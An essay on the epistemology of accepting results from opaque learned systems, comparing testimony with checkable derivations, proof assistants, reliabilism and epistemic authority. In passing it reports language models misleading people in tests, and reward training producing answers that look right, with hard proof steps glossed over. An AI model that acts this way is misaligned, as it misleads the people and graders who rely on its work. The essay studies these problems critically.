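# Testimony and Derivation as Grounds for Accepting a Learned System's Results

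## The question and the background it needs

A person can accept a computer system's report as testimony, which means taking it as true because the system produced it. Or the person can follow a derivation, a chain of steps that leads to the reported claim, and check each step without relying on the system. The choice now matters in practice for programs that learn from data, because these programs produce theorems that no person had proved, by processes that no person can follow.

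Suppose a system displays the sentence "8051 is not prime". A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself, so the sentence means that some other whole number divides 8051 exactly. Anna reads the sentence and believes it. Bernard reads it too, but the system also gives him the numbers 83 and 97, and he multiplies them: 83 × 100 is 8300, 83 × 3 is 249, and 8300 − 249 is 8051. Both now hold the same true belief. If Anna learned that the system gets most questions about primes wrong, she would lose her reason for believing it. Bernard would keep his, even if he learned that 83 and 97 had come from a random-number generator.

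The claim about 8051 is a result, meaning a claim that a system puts forward as true. Testimony is a source's statement that something is so, offered or taken as a reason to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can give testimony in the full sense, but Anna takes the output as testimony. A derivation is a sequence of steps from stated premises to a result, and a recipient can check each step without trusting whoever produced it. Bernard's derivation starts from the definition of a prime and the rules of arithmetic. He still relies on his eyesight and his memory of the multiplication table, but not on the system.

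The ground of a belief is the reason for which a person holds it. Philosophers call the link between the reason and the belief the basing relation, and they most often analyse it as a kind of causation. But not every cause of a belief is a ground for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* repeats an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not part of his evidence for that belief.

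What first prompted a belief can therefore differ from its ground, and the ground can change while the belief stays the same. If Anna multiplies 83 by 97 the next day, the system's output is still what first gave her the belief, but the belief can now rest on the multiplication. She may also have both grounds at once, even if the multiplication would be enough by itself. One way to test whether it would be enough for her is to ask if she would still believe that 8051 is not prime after learning that the system often errs.

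Having a derivation is also different from believing something because of it. If the system sends Anna the two factors and she never multiplies them, her belief has the same basis as before. Keith Lehrer devised a harder case, in which a superstitious lawyer works through a complicated argument that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer sees that the argument succeeds, but only his faith in a reading of the cards is strong enough to make him believe that the client is innocent. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, since a belief held solely because of the cards did not seem justified to him. The dispute matters less for Anna than it may seem to, because the lawyer has gone through the argument, while she has not multiplied the factors.

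### Learned systems and opacity

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Hinsen (2023), in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, describes how such systems change scientific computing. Since the 1940s people have mostly formulated the rules of automated reasoning themselves, as source code, whereas machine learning derives them from large amounts of data. The large language models behind today's chatbots are learned systems. Hinsen treats them as an extreme example of opaque software, meaning software whose output a user cannot easily relate to the input or judge to be correct.

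An ordinary program that answers the question about 8051 might be ten lines long. It divides 8051 by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and stops at the first number that leaves no remainder, which is 83. Anyone who can read the program can see why the answer is right and can tell which division the computer is performing at any point in the run.

A neural network, the usual form of a learned system, contains no such lines. It turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic operations. Numbers called weights fix those operations and so determine what the network does. A training program sets the weights. It measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting weights, which nobody wrote, do the job that written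 rules do in the ten-line program.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, draw the same contrast using a theorem instead of a single number. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the theorem to checking 1,834 graphs (diagrams of points and lines), which took a supercomputer more than a month. No one could read through the whole check, but Appel and Haken knew the procedure and could in principle say which graph the computer was examining and what it was doing with that graph.

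Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network trained on graphs that mathematicians have already sorted by whether four colours are enough to colour them. The network has never misclassified a graph. A mathematician runs it on the 1,834 graphs, and in about a minute it classifies them all as colourable. The network's record gives the mathematician strong inductive evidence that this is correct, but the mathematician cannot say how the network evaluated any of the graphs. Duede and Davey conclude that nobody can regard the network as having carried out the mathematician's reasoning, because nobody knows what procedure it followed.

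The usual term for this condition is epistemic opacity, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced for computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are, roughly, the elements that bear on whether its output is justified. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is thus relative to a person. The ten-line program is opaque to a reader who has never seen code and stops being so after a few lessons, but no amount of study will enable a human being to follow a month of a supercomputer's arithmetic.

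Appel and Haken's check is also essentially opaque on this definition, so the definition alone does not distinguish learned systems from other programs. Kathleen Creel's finer division does better. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises it as three things people may know: how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on a particular occasion, with its particular hardware and data. Appel and Haken lacked only a full view of the run. With a trained network, people do not know the algorithm either, because nobody can read a rule off the weights even when the owner prints them all out.

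More time might not help either. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) traces how Humphreys extended his idea to neural networks under the name "representational opacity". In a 2017 paper, he and Rafael Alvarado argued that opaque representations have features that match no familiar concept in language, and that some of them may be permanently unknowable. If they are right, someone who inspected every weight might still find nothing they could put into words.

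There is some disagreement about whether training is opaque too. Duede and Davey think it is not, since students in a first course on machine learning often write a training program themselves. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) holds that it is, and separates the opacity of the learning process from that of the finished network's predictions. The two positions are closer than they look, because the training algorithm is short and public, but the particular run that produces the weights uses a vast amount of data and is far too long for anyone to follow.

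Secrecy can also make a system opaque. If a company keeps a model private, outsiders cannot inspect even the readable parts. Publishing the model would remove that kind of opacity but would not reduce the model's complexity. In the broad sense that covers both secrecy and complexity, a system is opaque when people cannot follow or inspect the steps by which it reached its result.

### Proofs and the programs that check them

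An opaque system can produce readable output. If a large language model prints "8051 = 83 × 97", Bernard can check the equation as easily as if he had found it in a schoolbook. In mathematics, the most important readable output is a proof, and proofs come in two forms.

An informal proof is an argument, in ordinary language with some symbols, by which a mathematician tries to convince competent readers that a theorem is true. "8051 = 83 × 97, so 8051 is not prime" is a complete informal proof. It omits the multiplication, and the remark that 83 is neither 1 nor 8051, because the writer expects the reader to supply both. How much a writer can omit depends on the audience. Humphreys observes that one person may regard a step as part of the justification of a theorem while another finds it too trivial to keep. Research papers omit far larger steps, and errors in those steps go unnoticed. Simons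 Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes the common experience of thinking a proof complete and then finding a tiny mistake that invalidates it.

A formal proof has no gaps of this kind. Its author writes it in an artificial language with a fixed grammar, fixed axioms (statements accepted without proof) and fixed rules of inference. Every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of the rules. One familiar rule, modus ponens, permits the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". A formal proof that 8051 is not prime must derive the product of 83 and 97 from the definition of multiplication and separately establish that 83 differs from 1 and from 8051. Checking the proof takes patience but no mathematical insight, because each step only requires comparing strings of symbols with a rule. Formal proofs are long, however, and for most of the history of mathematics hardly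 anyone thought they were worth the effort.

A proof assistant is software that checks statements and proofs written in a formal language. Examples include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar, but Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is the one mathematicians have adopted most widely. Its users give short commands, called tactics, and the software fills in the detailed inferences. They also draw on a shared library of mathematics that others have already formalized, so each new proof can start from earlier ones. The version of a theorem that a user enters is called its formal statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that this statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the user intended.

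The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks every inference, and the correctness of the check depends on it. Tactics are complicated and may contain bugs, but in Lean a tactic only constructs a candidate proof in a minimal core language. The kernel then accepts or rejects that proof, and checking such proofs is all it does. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem past a sound kernel. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the purpose of this design is to let a person have the finished proof checked without trusting the rest of the software. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the user's file and the files it imports. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and a user can print the axioms on which any theorem depends.

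Kernels can have bugs too, and programmers have written several independently, in different programming languages, so that one can check another. All of them are ordinary programs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the statistical character of current AI models with the older, more literal style of computing in Lean's checker. An opaque system can thus write a proof, and a program with readable rules can check it. Duede and Davey base their account of mathematical knowledge from AI on this pairing.

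The question is urgent because people cannot simply rederive whatever learned systems produce. Even before such systems, no mathematician could verify every result that new work required, and most relied on authors they knew or journals they trusted, which the Simons Foundation calls a "trust bottleneck". The volume of results is now far greater. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in a single week. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), even experts could not understand some of them, and the company soon retracted or amended several. Length is another obstacle. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 fills 17 million lines of Lean (Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A mathematician who wants to build on results like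 these is often in Anna's position, or somewhere between hers and Bernard's.

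## Testimony, and whether a machine can give it

Anna's belief about 8051 rests on an ordinary kind of ground, although its source is unusual. People believe most of what they do about history, medicine or distant places because someone said or wrote it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers mostly agree that people can learn from one another's word, but they disagree about why it should be a reason to believe anything. The answer affects whether a machine's output can be a reason of the same kind.

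### Why another's word is a reason to believe

Hume thought that a report is evidence like any other. People learn from experience that reports of certain kinds usually match the facts, much as they learn that smoke usually means fire, and they draw the inference. The usual name for this position is reductionism, because it reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference. Anna's reasoning would go like this:

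1. The system displayed "8051 is not prime".
2. What the system displays about primes is usually right.
3. So 8051 is probably not prime.

Anna needs support for the second line that does not ultimately rest on testimony. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* separates reductionists by the support they demand. Global reductionists want evidence that people in general tend to speak the truth. This is hard to get without circularity, because someone who checks Alice's reports by asking Bill must then check Bill's. Nobody has personally confirmed more than a small fraction of what others have told them about biology or the past. Local reductionists want evidence only about this speaker, on this subject and occasion. That is easier to get, since anyone who doubts a friend's report of a new puppy can go and see it. But a three-year-old has had little chance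 to check what her parents say, and she surely learns from them. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel also seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. If reductionism is right, much of what we ordinarily take ourselves to know may not count as knowledge.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, compared testimony to eyesight. People trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, until something gives them a reason not to. Reid thought that God or nature had given human beings a disposition to tell the truth and another to believe what they hear, so a hearer may also trust a speaker by default. On this view, called non-reductionism, the hearer needs no positive evidence about the speaker, only the absence of defeaters, which are reasons to think the report is false or unreliable.

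Two later philosophers defended the default by argument alone, without relying on evidence about human nature. C. A. J. Coady started from the fact that people understand one another. Nobody could work out what a community's words meant unless its reports mostly fitted the facts, so a community whose reports were mostly false would be one whose reports nobody could interpret. Tyler Burge's argument, from 1993, is more direct:

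1. If a hearer can understand a message, then, unless something suggests otherwise, it comes from a rational source or from something a rational source relies on.
2. Unless something suggests otherwise, a rational source is a source of truth, because reason aims at truth.
3. So a hearer may accept an intelligible message as true unless there is a stronger reason not to.

Critics reply that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to trust or doubt the report, and it seems foolish to believe it. The objection is stronger for learned systems than for human strangers. Training makes a language model's output fluent whether or not it is true, so being able to understand the output is weak evidence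 that it came from a rational source. Lackey proposes a compromise in which the hearer needs some positive reason to believe the speaker, though a weaker one than reductionists demand, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that these accounts leave out what a speaker does in telling somebody something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A fingerprint in an ice-cream shop is evidence that its owner was there, whatever the owner intended. But a woman who tells a friend that the shop is open is inviting the friend to trust her, and she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. Her assurance counts in favour of the claim only because she means it to and the friend recognises that she does. Defenders of the assurance view conclude that an assurance is a different kind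 of reason from evidence, one that a person gives to another.

Lackey replies by adding an eavesdropper. Evelyn overhears the conversation, knows as much about the speaker as the friend does, and comes to believe that the shop is open. Nobody has assured her of anything, yet her belief seems no worse supported than the friend's. The assurance view does seem right, though, that only the friend can reproach the speaker if the shop turns out to be shut.

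### Experts and the results they have not checked

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that experts, like laypeople, depend on testimony. It considers a person B who has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe some claim. B may not have done A's inquiry, and may be unable to do it or even to understand A's reasons. Hardwig held that B can still believe the claim rationally, because otherwise the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would become, since no one person could hold all the evidence.

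His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors on the production of charmed particles. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

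Hardwig describes the structure as a chain. One scientist knows *m* and another knows *n*. A third relies on the first for *m* and works out that *m* implies *o*. A fourth relies on the others for *n* and *o*, and works out that together they imply *p*. No one in the chain has all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig says that either a person can know *p* "vicariously", without possessing the evidence for it, or the community knows *p* and no individual does.

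He also made a stronger claim, that B's reasons are not evidence for *p* at all, because B's finding out about A's evidence does not strengthen the case for *p*. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* recommends dropping that claim and keeping the dependence. This seems right. When Anna learns that a reliable system has displayed a sentence, she has more reason than before to think the sentence true, even though her learning this adds no new proof.

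Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, has a different complaint. Hardwig took some trouble to defend the principle that if A knows that B knows *p*, then A knows *p*, but Kappel points out that it follows almost at once from two widely accepted assumptions. The first is that nobody can know something false, so "B knows *p*" implies *p*. The second is that people know whatever they see follows from things they know. The difficult case is when A cannot establish that B did the work properly, which Kappel thinks is usual in science. He argues that A can still gain knowledge by trusting B, if A's trust is selective and responds to warning signs.

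Even mathematicians rely on testimony, though a trained reader can in principle go through any published proof. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) reports that some mathematicians reprove even classical theorems before using them, but many accept published results without checking the proofs. It quotes Thomas Hales on a proof by Frederick Almgren whose preprint runs to 1,728 pages. Hales said he would feel very fortunate to work through it in a year, and he wondered whether the reputations of the author and the editors were enough to let him cite it.

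Refereeing gives less protection than outsiders may expect. A mathematics journal typically sends a paper to a single referee, and mathematicians disagree about whether checking the proofs is part of the referee's job. One told an interviewer that a referee short of time tends to think the author is responsible for correctness. Melvyn Nathanson wrote in an opinion piece that most papers in most refereed journals do not really get refereed, though he had no survey to support this.

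According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they will rely on it unread. Experts with different backgrounds check in different ways, so each report of no errors makes a substantial error less likely. Several runs of one learned system give much weaker assurance, because they may well miss the same errors.

### What each account implies for a learned system

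Reductionism can easily be applied to machines. Anna's three-line argument depends only on how often the system is right, not on whether it has a mind. But the argument would work just as well for smoke or a barometer. Reductionists can accept a machine's output as a reason to believe because they don't give a person's word any special standing.

Default trust is harder to extend to a learned system. Reid's version rests on human dispositions, and a learned system is not human. Coady's argument concerns communities of speakers, but a language model that learned its words from human text could be perfectly intelligible and still be wrong most of the time. Burge's first premise is broader because it covers things that rational beings rely on, and he later applied the argument to computer proof.

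The assurance view excludes machines unless they can intend to give an assurance and answer for it. Several philosophers who do not hold that view also reserve testimony for people. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) collects their reasons. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers can rightly believe them. Lackey holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. Sanford Goldberg requires a testifier whom others can assess as rational and responsible. He observes that if a computer produces false information, people blame the programmer or the way someone used the program rather than the computer.

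According to Freiman, this consensus assumes that a testifier must have intentions, be open to criticism for what it says, and be something people can trust in the full sense, which includes the possibility of betrayal. He grants that AI systems meet none of these conditions, but objects that people learn things from chatbots anyway and that the theory of testimony does not account for this. He therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". It covers output that states a proposition or lets a person infer one, that an AI generates with no other human directly involved, and that the person experiences much like human testimony. He leaves responsibility with the people and institutions behind the system.

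The proposal names the phenomenon but does little to explain when a person should believe the output. Under Freiman's definition, someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the output is true. The definition does not require reliability, so a chatbot's lucky guess would qualify. The requirement of human-like experience is also odd in a theory of knowledge, because a more lifelike voice does not make a false sentence true.

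One of Lackey's examples does more to support the case for machines. Stella, a creationist, teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this and so does not know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her. If they do, a system's lack of beliefs does not by itself stop people from gaining knowledge from its output. The example is limited, however, because Stella intends to inform her class and is repeating textbooks whose authors did know. When a learned system produces a new theorem, there may be no earlier author who knew it.

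Billy Wheeler has proposed a criterion for testifiers that some machines might meet. As Iizuka (2024) reports in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, the criterion is that a testifier can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. A thermometer fails because it cannot show different temperatures to different people. Iizuka doubted that chatbots such as ChatGPT had this ability, but that doubt looks weaker now that researchers have found language models misleading people in tests. In *How is "AI testimony" possible*, Weng Hong (2026) also argues from deception, and concludes that machines can give testimony without any halfway category such as the "quasi-testimony" that Freiman has used. The criterion is strange, though, because a system meets it by acquiring an ability that gives people a reason to distrust it.

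The main rival view treats a machine's output as an instrument reading. Iizuka sets out Ernest Sosa's account, on which a belief based on an instrument is justified if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as past success or someone else's recommendation. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller objected that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so no such belief could be justified. Iizuka answers that people rarely believe the exact reading. Someone who sees a clock showing six seconds past 1:55 normally believes that it is about 1:55, and the clock is reliable enough for that.

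Freiman also worries that accounts of instruments deal with pointers and dials, while chatbots produce sentences. But a thermometer that announced "twenty-six degrees" aloud would give its owner no new kind of reason to believe the reading.

Iizuka takes this reply to Freiman and Miller further by moving the distinction from the source to the recipient. A recipient treats a source as a testifier when they accept its sentence at face value, and as an instrument when they interpret the sentence and believe something other than what it states. People treat other people in both ways. If a colleague always promises a draft "tomorrow" and always delivers it on Friday, his promise is a good instrument for predicting that the draft will arrive on Friday. Similarly, a mathematician who sees a chatbot describe a proof as "complete and rigorous" may conclude only that there is now an argument worth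 reading.

A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), recommends that philosophers model AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while accepting that they may not be, instead of adjusting the concept of testimony to fit machines. It groups Freiman with others who revise old concepts or coin new ones, and argues that this does little to settle the important questions, such as which systems to rely on. The modelling method comes from Mary Hesse's work on analogy in science. Physicists once modelled a gas as tiny billiard balls. Motion and impact carried over from the balls to the molecules, colour did not, and the remaining properties were worth investigating because nobody yet knew whether they carried over.

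Like a person giving testimony, a learned system can have a record of past accuracy and can conflict with other sources, but it probably does not fear disgrace. We would have to test whether its confident tone indicates accuracy, as it sometimes does in people. The comparison lets a philosopher ask these questions without first deciding whether the system has intentions. But it can mislead people who forget which features of human testimony do not carry over, which is easy to do with fluent chatbots.

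### A thermometer, a calculator, a chatbot and a company

On nearly every account, a thermometer gives no testimony. It shows 26 °C because heat has expanded a liquid or changed an electrical resistance, and if it is broken, its wrong reading is not a lie. Its user has good reason to believe the temperature is about 26 °C if the thermometer works and the user has some basis for thinking that it does, as Sosa requires.

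A calculator that shows 8051 after someone enters 83 × 97 is closer to language, since the keys and the display together express an equation. But its designers fixed the meaning of the display in advance, and the calculator cannot vary its answer to suit the user. Sosa's account covers this case easily. If the answer were wrong, the owner would complain to the manufacturer, as Goldberg's remark about blame suggests.

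The comparison with instruments fits a chatbot less well. Nobody decided in advance what its sentences would be, and rewording a question may change the answer. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill asks who is testifying when a chatbot answers, and considers whether it might be the people who collectively wrote the training text. That is quite plausible for a well-known fact, such as that Jimmy Carter was the 39th president of the United States, because many people have written it down and the answer passes on what they wrote. But when the answer is a theorem that nobody had yet proved, none of those writers was in a position to vouch for it.

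How far a reader can compensate for an unreliable chatbot depends on how well the reader can tell true answers from false ones. Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's output is true, and let *b* be the reader's skill, meaning the probability of believing a true output and also the probability of ignoring a false one. The reader then believes a true output with probability *ab* and a false one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an output the reader believes is true is

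*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the chatbot is right 60 per cent of the time and the reader judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93 per cent. A skilled reader can therefore form reliable beliefs from a mediocre source. But if a reader cannot tell a true result from a false one, *b* is 0.5 and the formula gives *a*, here 60 per cent. Many readers of a new theorem are in or near that position, so their belief can be no more reliable than the system is on results of that kind. Iizuka adds that it is unknown whether the signs people use to spot human falsehoods work on machines.

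When a company announces that its model has proved a theorem, the announcement and the model's output need separate treatment. The output is text that purports to be a proof. The company states that the model produced it, and usually also that the theorem is true. Even Fricker and Goldberg could accept the company's statement as testimony, because people decided to make it, intend the public to believe it, and can be held responsible if it is wrong. After OpenAI's mass release of papers in October 2026, the company retracted or amended several of them, as an accountable speaker would, although this also suggests that it had vouched for results it had not checked.

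But the company may know very little about the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a report by a United Nations population commission whose 47 members had divided the work among themselves. One claim in the report combined several members' findings, and before the report came out, no member believed it or had grounds to believe it. The commission still seems to have testified to that claim. If so, a company could testify to a theorem whose proof none of its employees has read. Philosophers known as deflationists hold that a group's testimony is the testimony of some individual, not of the group itself. They would look for the person who vouched for the theorem and ask what that person had checked. Whichever theory is right, that question is useful to someone deciding whether to believe the announcement.

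The company can pass on only the grounds it has. David Owens and others hold that a hearer inherits the speaker's justification, so a person who accepts a theorem on a mathematician's word has a belief that rests on the mathematician's proof. If the company believes the theorem only because its model has usually been right, the hearer inherits only that track record, meaning how often past results of the kind proved right when people checked them independently. The company's announcement then gives the hearer someone to blame if the theorem is wrong, but doesn't add a check on the result. If the company's mathematicians did work through the proof, the announcement also passes on their judgement, and the hearer has a better reason to believe the theorem than the model's output alone would give.

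A company that sells access to a model also profits when the public thinks the model is brilliant. Hardwig allowed that laypeople may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. He thought such suspicions matter less to the expert's peers, who can test the argument and will detect a colleague's bias. Readers who have only the company's announcement therefore have to take its interest into account, while mathematicians who can read the proof may set it aside.

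### Epistemic authority

Some speakers deserve more than ordinary trust. A botanist with a doctorate who identifies a plant as poison oak gives a better reason to keep away from it than a neighbour who knows a little about plants. An epistemic authority is an expert on a subject who is also better placed than the hearer to judge it. Linda Zagzebski argued in a 2012 book that the fact that an authority believes a claim p "replaces my other reasons relevant to p and is not simply added to them". Philosophers call this preemption. On this view, someone who learns the botanist's opinion should stop weighing the shape of the leaves for herself.

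Arithmetic shows why this might be good advice. Suppose an authority answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, Clara answers 70 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 32 of every 100 questions, and the authority will be right on 28.5 of those. If Clara sides with herself whenever she feels strongly, and she is no more likely to be right when she does, she will do worse than if she had always deferred.

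Katherine Dormandy and Lackey reply that an authority's word is a very strong reason, which a person should combine with their other reasons. The same figures give this view some support. The authority is right about 98 per cent of the time when Clara agrees and about 89 per cent of the time when she disagrees. If Clara discards her own view, she will be 95 per cent confident in both cases, so her confidence will be slightly off in both. Her view therefore carries information, and the better argument for discarding it is that people tend to give their own opinions too much weight.

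Lackey also gives an example in which preemption goes badly wrong. A pastor who is otherwise reliable tells a member of his congregation that women are inherently inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has none left for rejecting what he says, and preemption seems to justify the belief. A defender could answer that the pastor is no authority on that subject, but the congregant would need her own reasons to see that, and preemption requires her to set them aside.

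Recent work has begun to extend these ideas to AI. *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* concludes that in limited circumstances a language model can be a credible expert, although it cannot be a credible testifier of the ordinary kind. This description suits a system that is very good at certain problems but cannot give anyone its word. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* interprets Amber Ross's work on when people should defer to opaque AI systems as an example of reasoning about a machine by analogy with a human testifier.

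The case for preemption requires only that the authority be more accurate, not that it have beliefs, so it could apply to a learned system as easily as to a botanist. A person with no mathematical training loses little by deferring, since her own opinion about a new theorem is almost no evidence of whether it is true. A mathematician has more to lose, because the 95 per cent in Clara's example is an average over many questions, and she may find a specific fault in the proof she is reading. If she sees that one line does not follow from those before it, she should keep that reason for rejecting the proof, however good the system's record is, because a single invalid step means that the proof, as written, does not establish the theorem.

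## Track record as a reason to believe a machine's results

Clara did well to defer to an authority who was right 95 per cent of the time. Somebody had to check the authority's past answers to get that figure, and Clara has to assume that the next answer resembles them. When a system is opaque, its track record is often the only reason anyone has for believing a result. The strength of that reason depends on which answers people checked, who picked them, and how much the new result differs from them.

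### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup that a bad machine makes by luck is no reason to expect another.

In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. On their account, researchers are justified in believing what a simulation shows if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They do not have to survey its steps, which no human could do. In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the account to artificial intelligence in medicine.

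Since nobody can establish reliability by inspecting the steps, the evidence for it has to come from outside. Durán and Formanek name four sources:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its output with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other divided the population into small map cells. A result that appears in both is less likely to be an artefact of either.
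- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** This is a track record in the everyday sense.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

They offer no way to measure how much each source adds to reliability. Verification is much less useful for a learned system, because nobody wrote down the rule that the network is supposed to follow. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when companies have trained them on much the same text. The case for believing a learned system's results therefore has to rest mostly on validation and past performance.

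This account starts from the view that some opacity is unavoidable. Julian Newman had already denied this, because he thought that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering and that a well-designed program is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose, so that a programmer can use a component without knowing how it works inside. Newman's remedy of better design is also not available for a trained network's weights, because no one designed them.

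One difficulty for computational reliabilism is that the test of reliability may itself be unreliable. If the program that supplies a simulation's random numbers is faulty, researchers cannot trust the results. Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require that a researcher who relies on a verification procedure be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable, and those reasons depend on further procedures. They admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

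In practice, a machine's track record often rests on measurements that do not involve the machine. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may trust opaque learned methods to reconstruct images of black holes only where other methods can independently check the results. Where such checks exist, they see little need for the learned methods to be explainable.

Reliabilism in general also faces an old objection, which philosophers call the generality problem. Any output belongs to many processes at once. A new theorem might be an output of a certain model, of that model in number theory, and of that model on a problem that people have failed to solve for fifty years. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and reliabilism doesn't determine which one matters. Philosophers have not generally agreed on a reply. The problem is practical for learned systems because their success rates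 differ enormously between kinds of questions.

### What a bare assertion is worth

Suppose that people put many claims to a system, some true and some false, and the system either asserts each claim or declines to. Let *h* be the proportion of true claims that it asserts and *f* the proportion of false claims that it asserts. Let *p* be the prior, meaning the probability that a recipient gives the claim before hearing from the system. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is true once the system has asserted it is

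*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a system asserts 90 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. Among 1,000 claims with a prior probability of 0.5, about 500 are true. The system asserts 450 of those and 25 of the 500 false ones, so the probability that an asserted claim is true is 450/475, or about 0.95. If the prior is 0.1, only 100 of the 1,000 claims are true. The system asserts 90 of those and 45 of the 900 false ones, so the probability is 90/135, or about 0.67. If the prior is 0.01, the probability is only about 0.15.

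The system is equally good in all three cases, but the number of false claims it has the opportunity to assert differs. A bare assertion is therefore least able to settle the results people find most exciting, such as the refutation of a conjecture that nearly every expert believed.

The calculation needs two rates, the share of true claims that the system asserts (*h*) and the share of false claims that it asserts (*f*), and a single figure for "accuracy" can obscure both. If a system asserts everything put to it, *h* and *f* both equal 1, and its assertions do not change the prior. A cautious system can be much more informative than one that asserts freely. If it asserts only 30 per cent of true claims and 0.5 per cent of false ones, its assertion raises a prior of 0.1 to about 0.87. Once the recipient has checked a derivation, the relevant rates are those of the checking rather than those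 of the system.

People also have to estimate the rates from a limited number of cases. Suppose testers give a system 20 false claims and it asserts none of them. A system that asserts 14 per cent of false claims would still produce this result about one time in twenty. If *f* really is 14 per cent and *h* is 90 per cent, an assertion raises a prior of 0.1 to only about 0.42.

### From checked questions to unchecked ones

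A track record consists of results that somebody was able to check, and these tend to be the easier ones. Suppose a system asserts 90 per cent of true claims at both textbook and research level, but asserts 5 per cent of false claims at textbook level and 30 per cent at research level. If it asserts a research-level claim with a prior probability of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.25. A person who knew only the textbook record would wrongly put it at 0.67.

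One reason to expect the error rate to rise in this way is that a hard problem offers many arguments that almost work and few that do. Training can also contribute. When people reward a model for answers that graders accept, the reward favours whatever looks right in cases where the graders can't recognise what is correct. Consistent with this, the mathematicians who refereed the second round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, found that the systems' solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the most difficult ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments".

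A system has no track record on questions that nobody can check, so its error rate on them has to be estimated from other kinds of questions. People can reduce the difference by testing the system on the hardest problems whose answers someone knows but has kept secret. This extends the record only as far as human knowledge.

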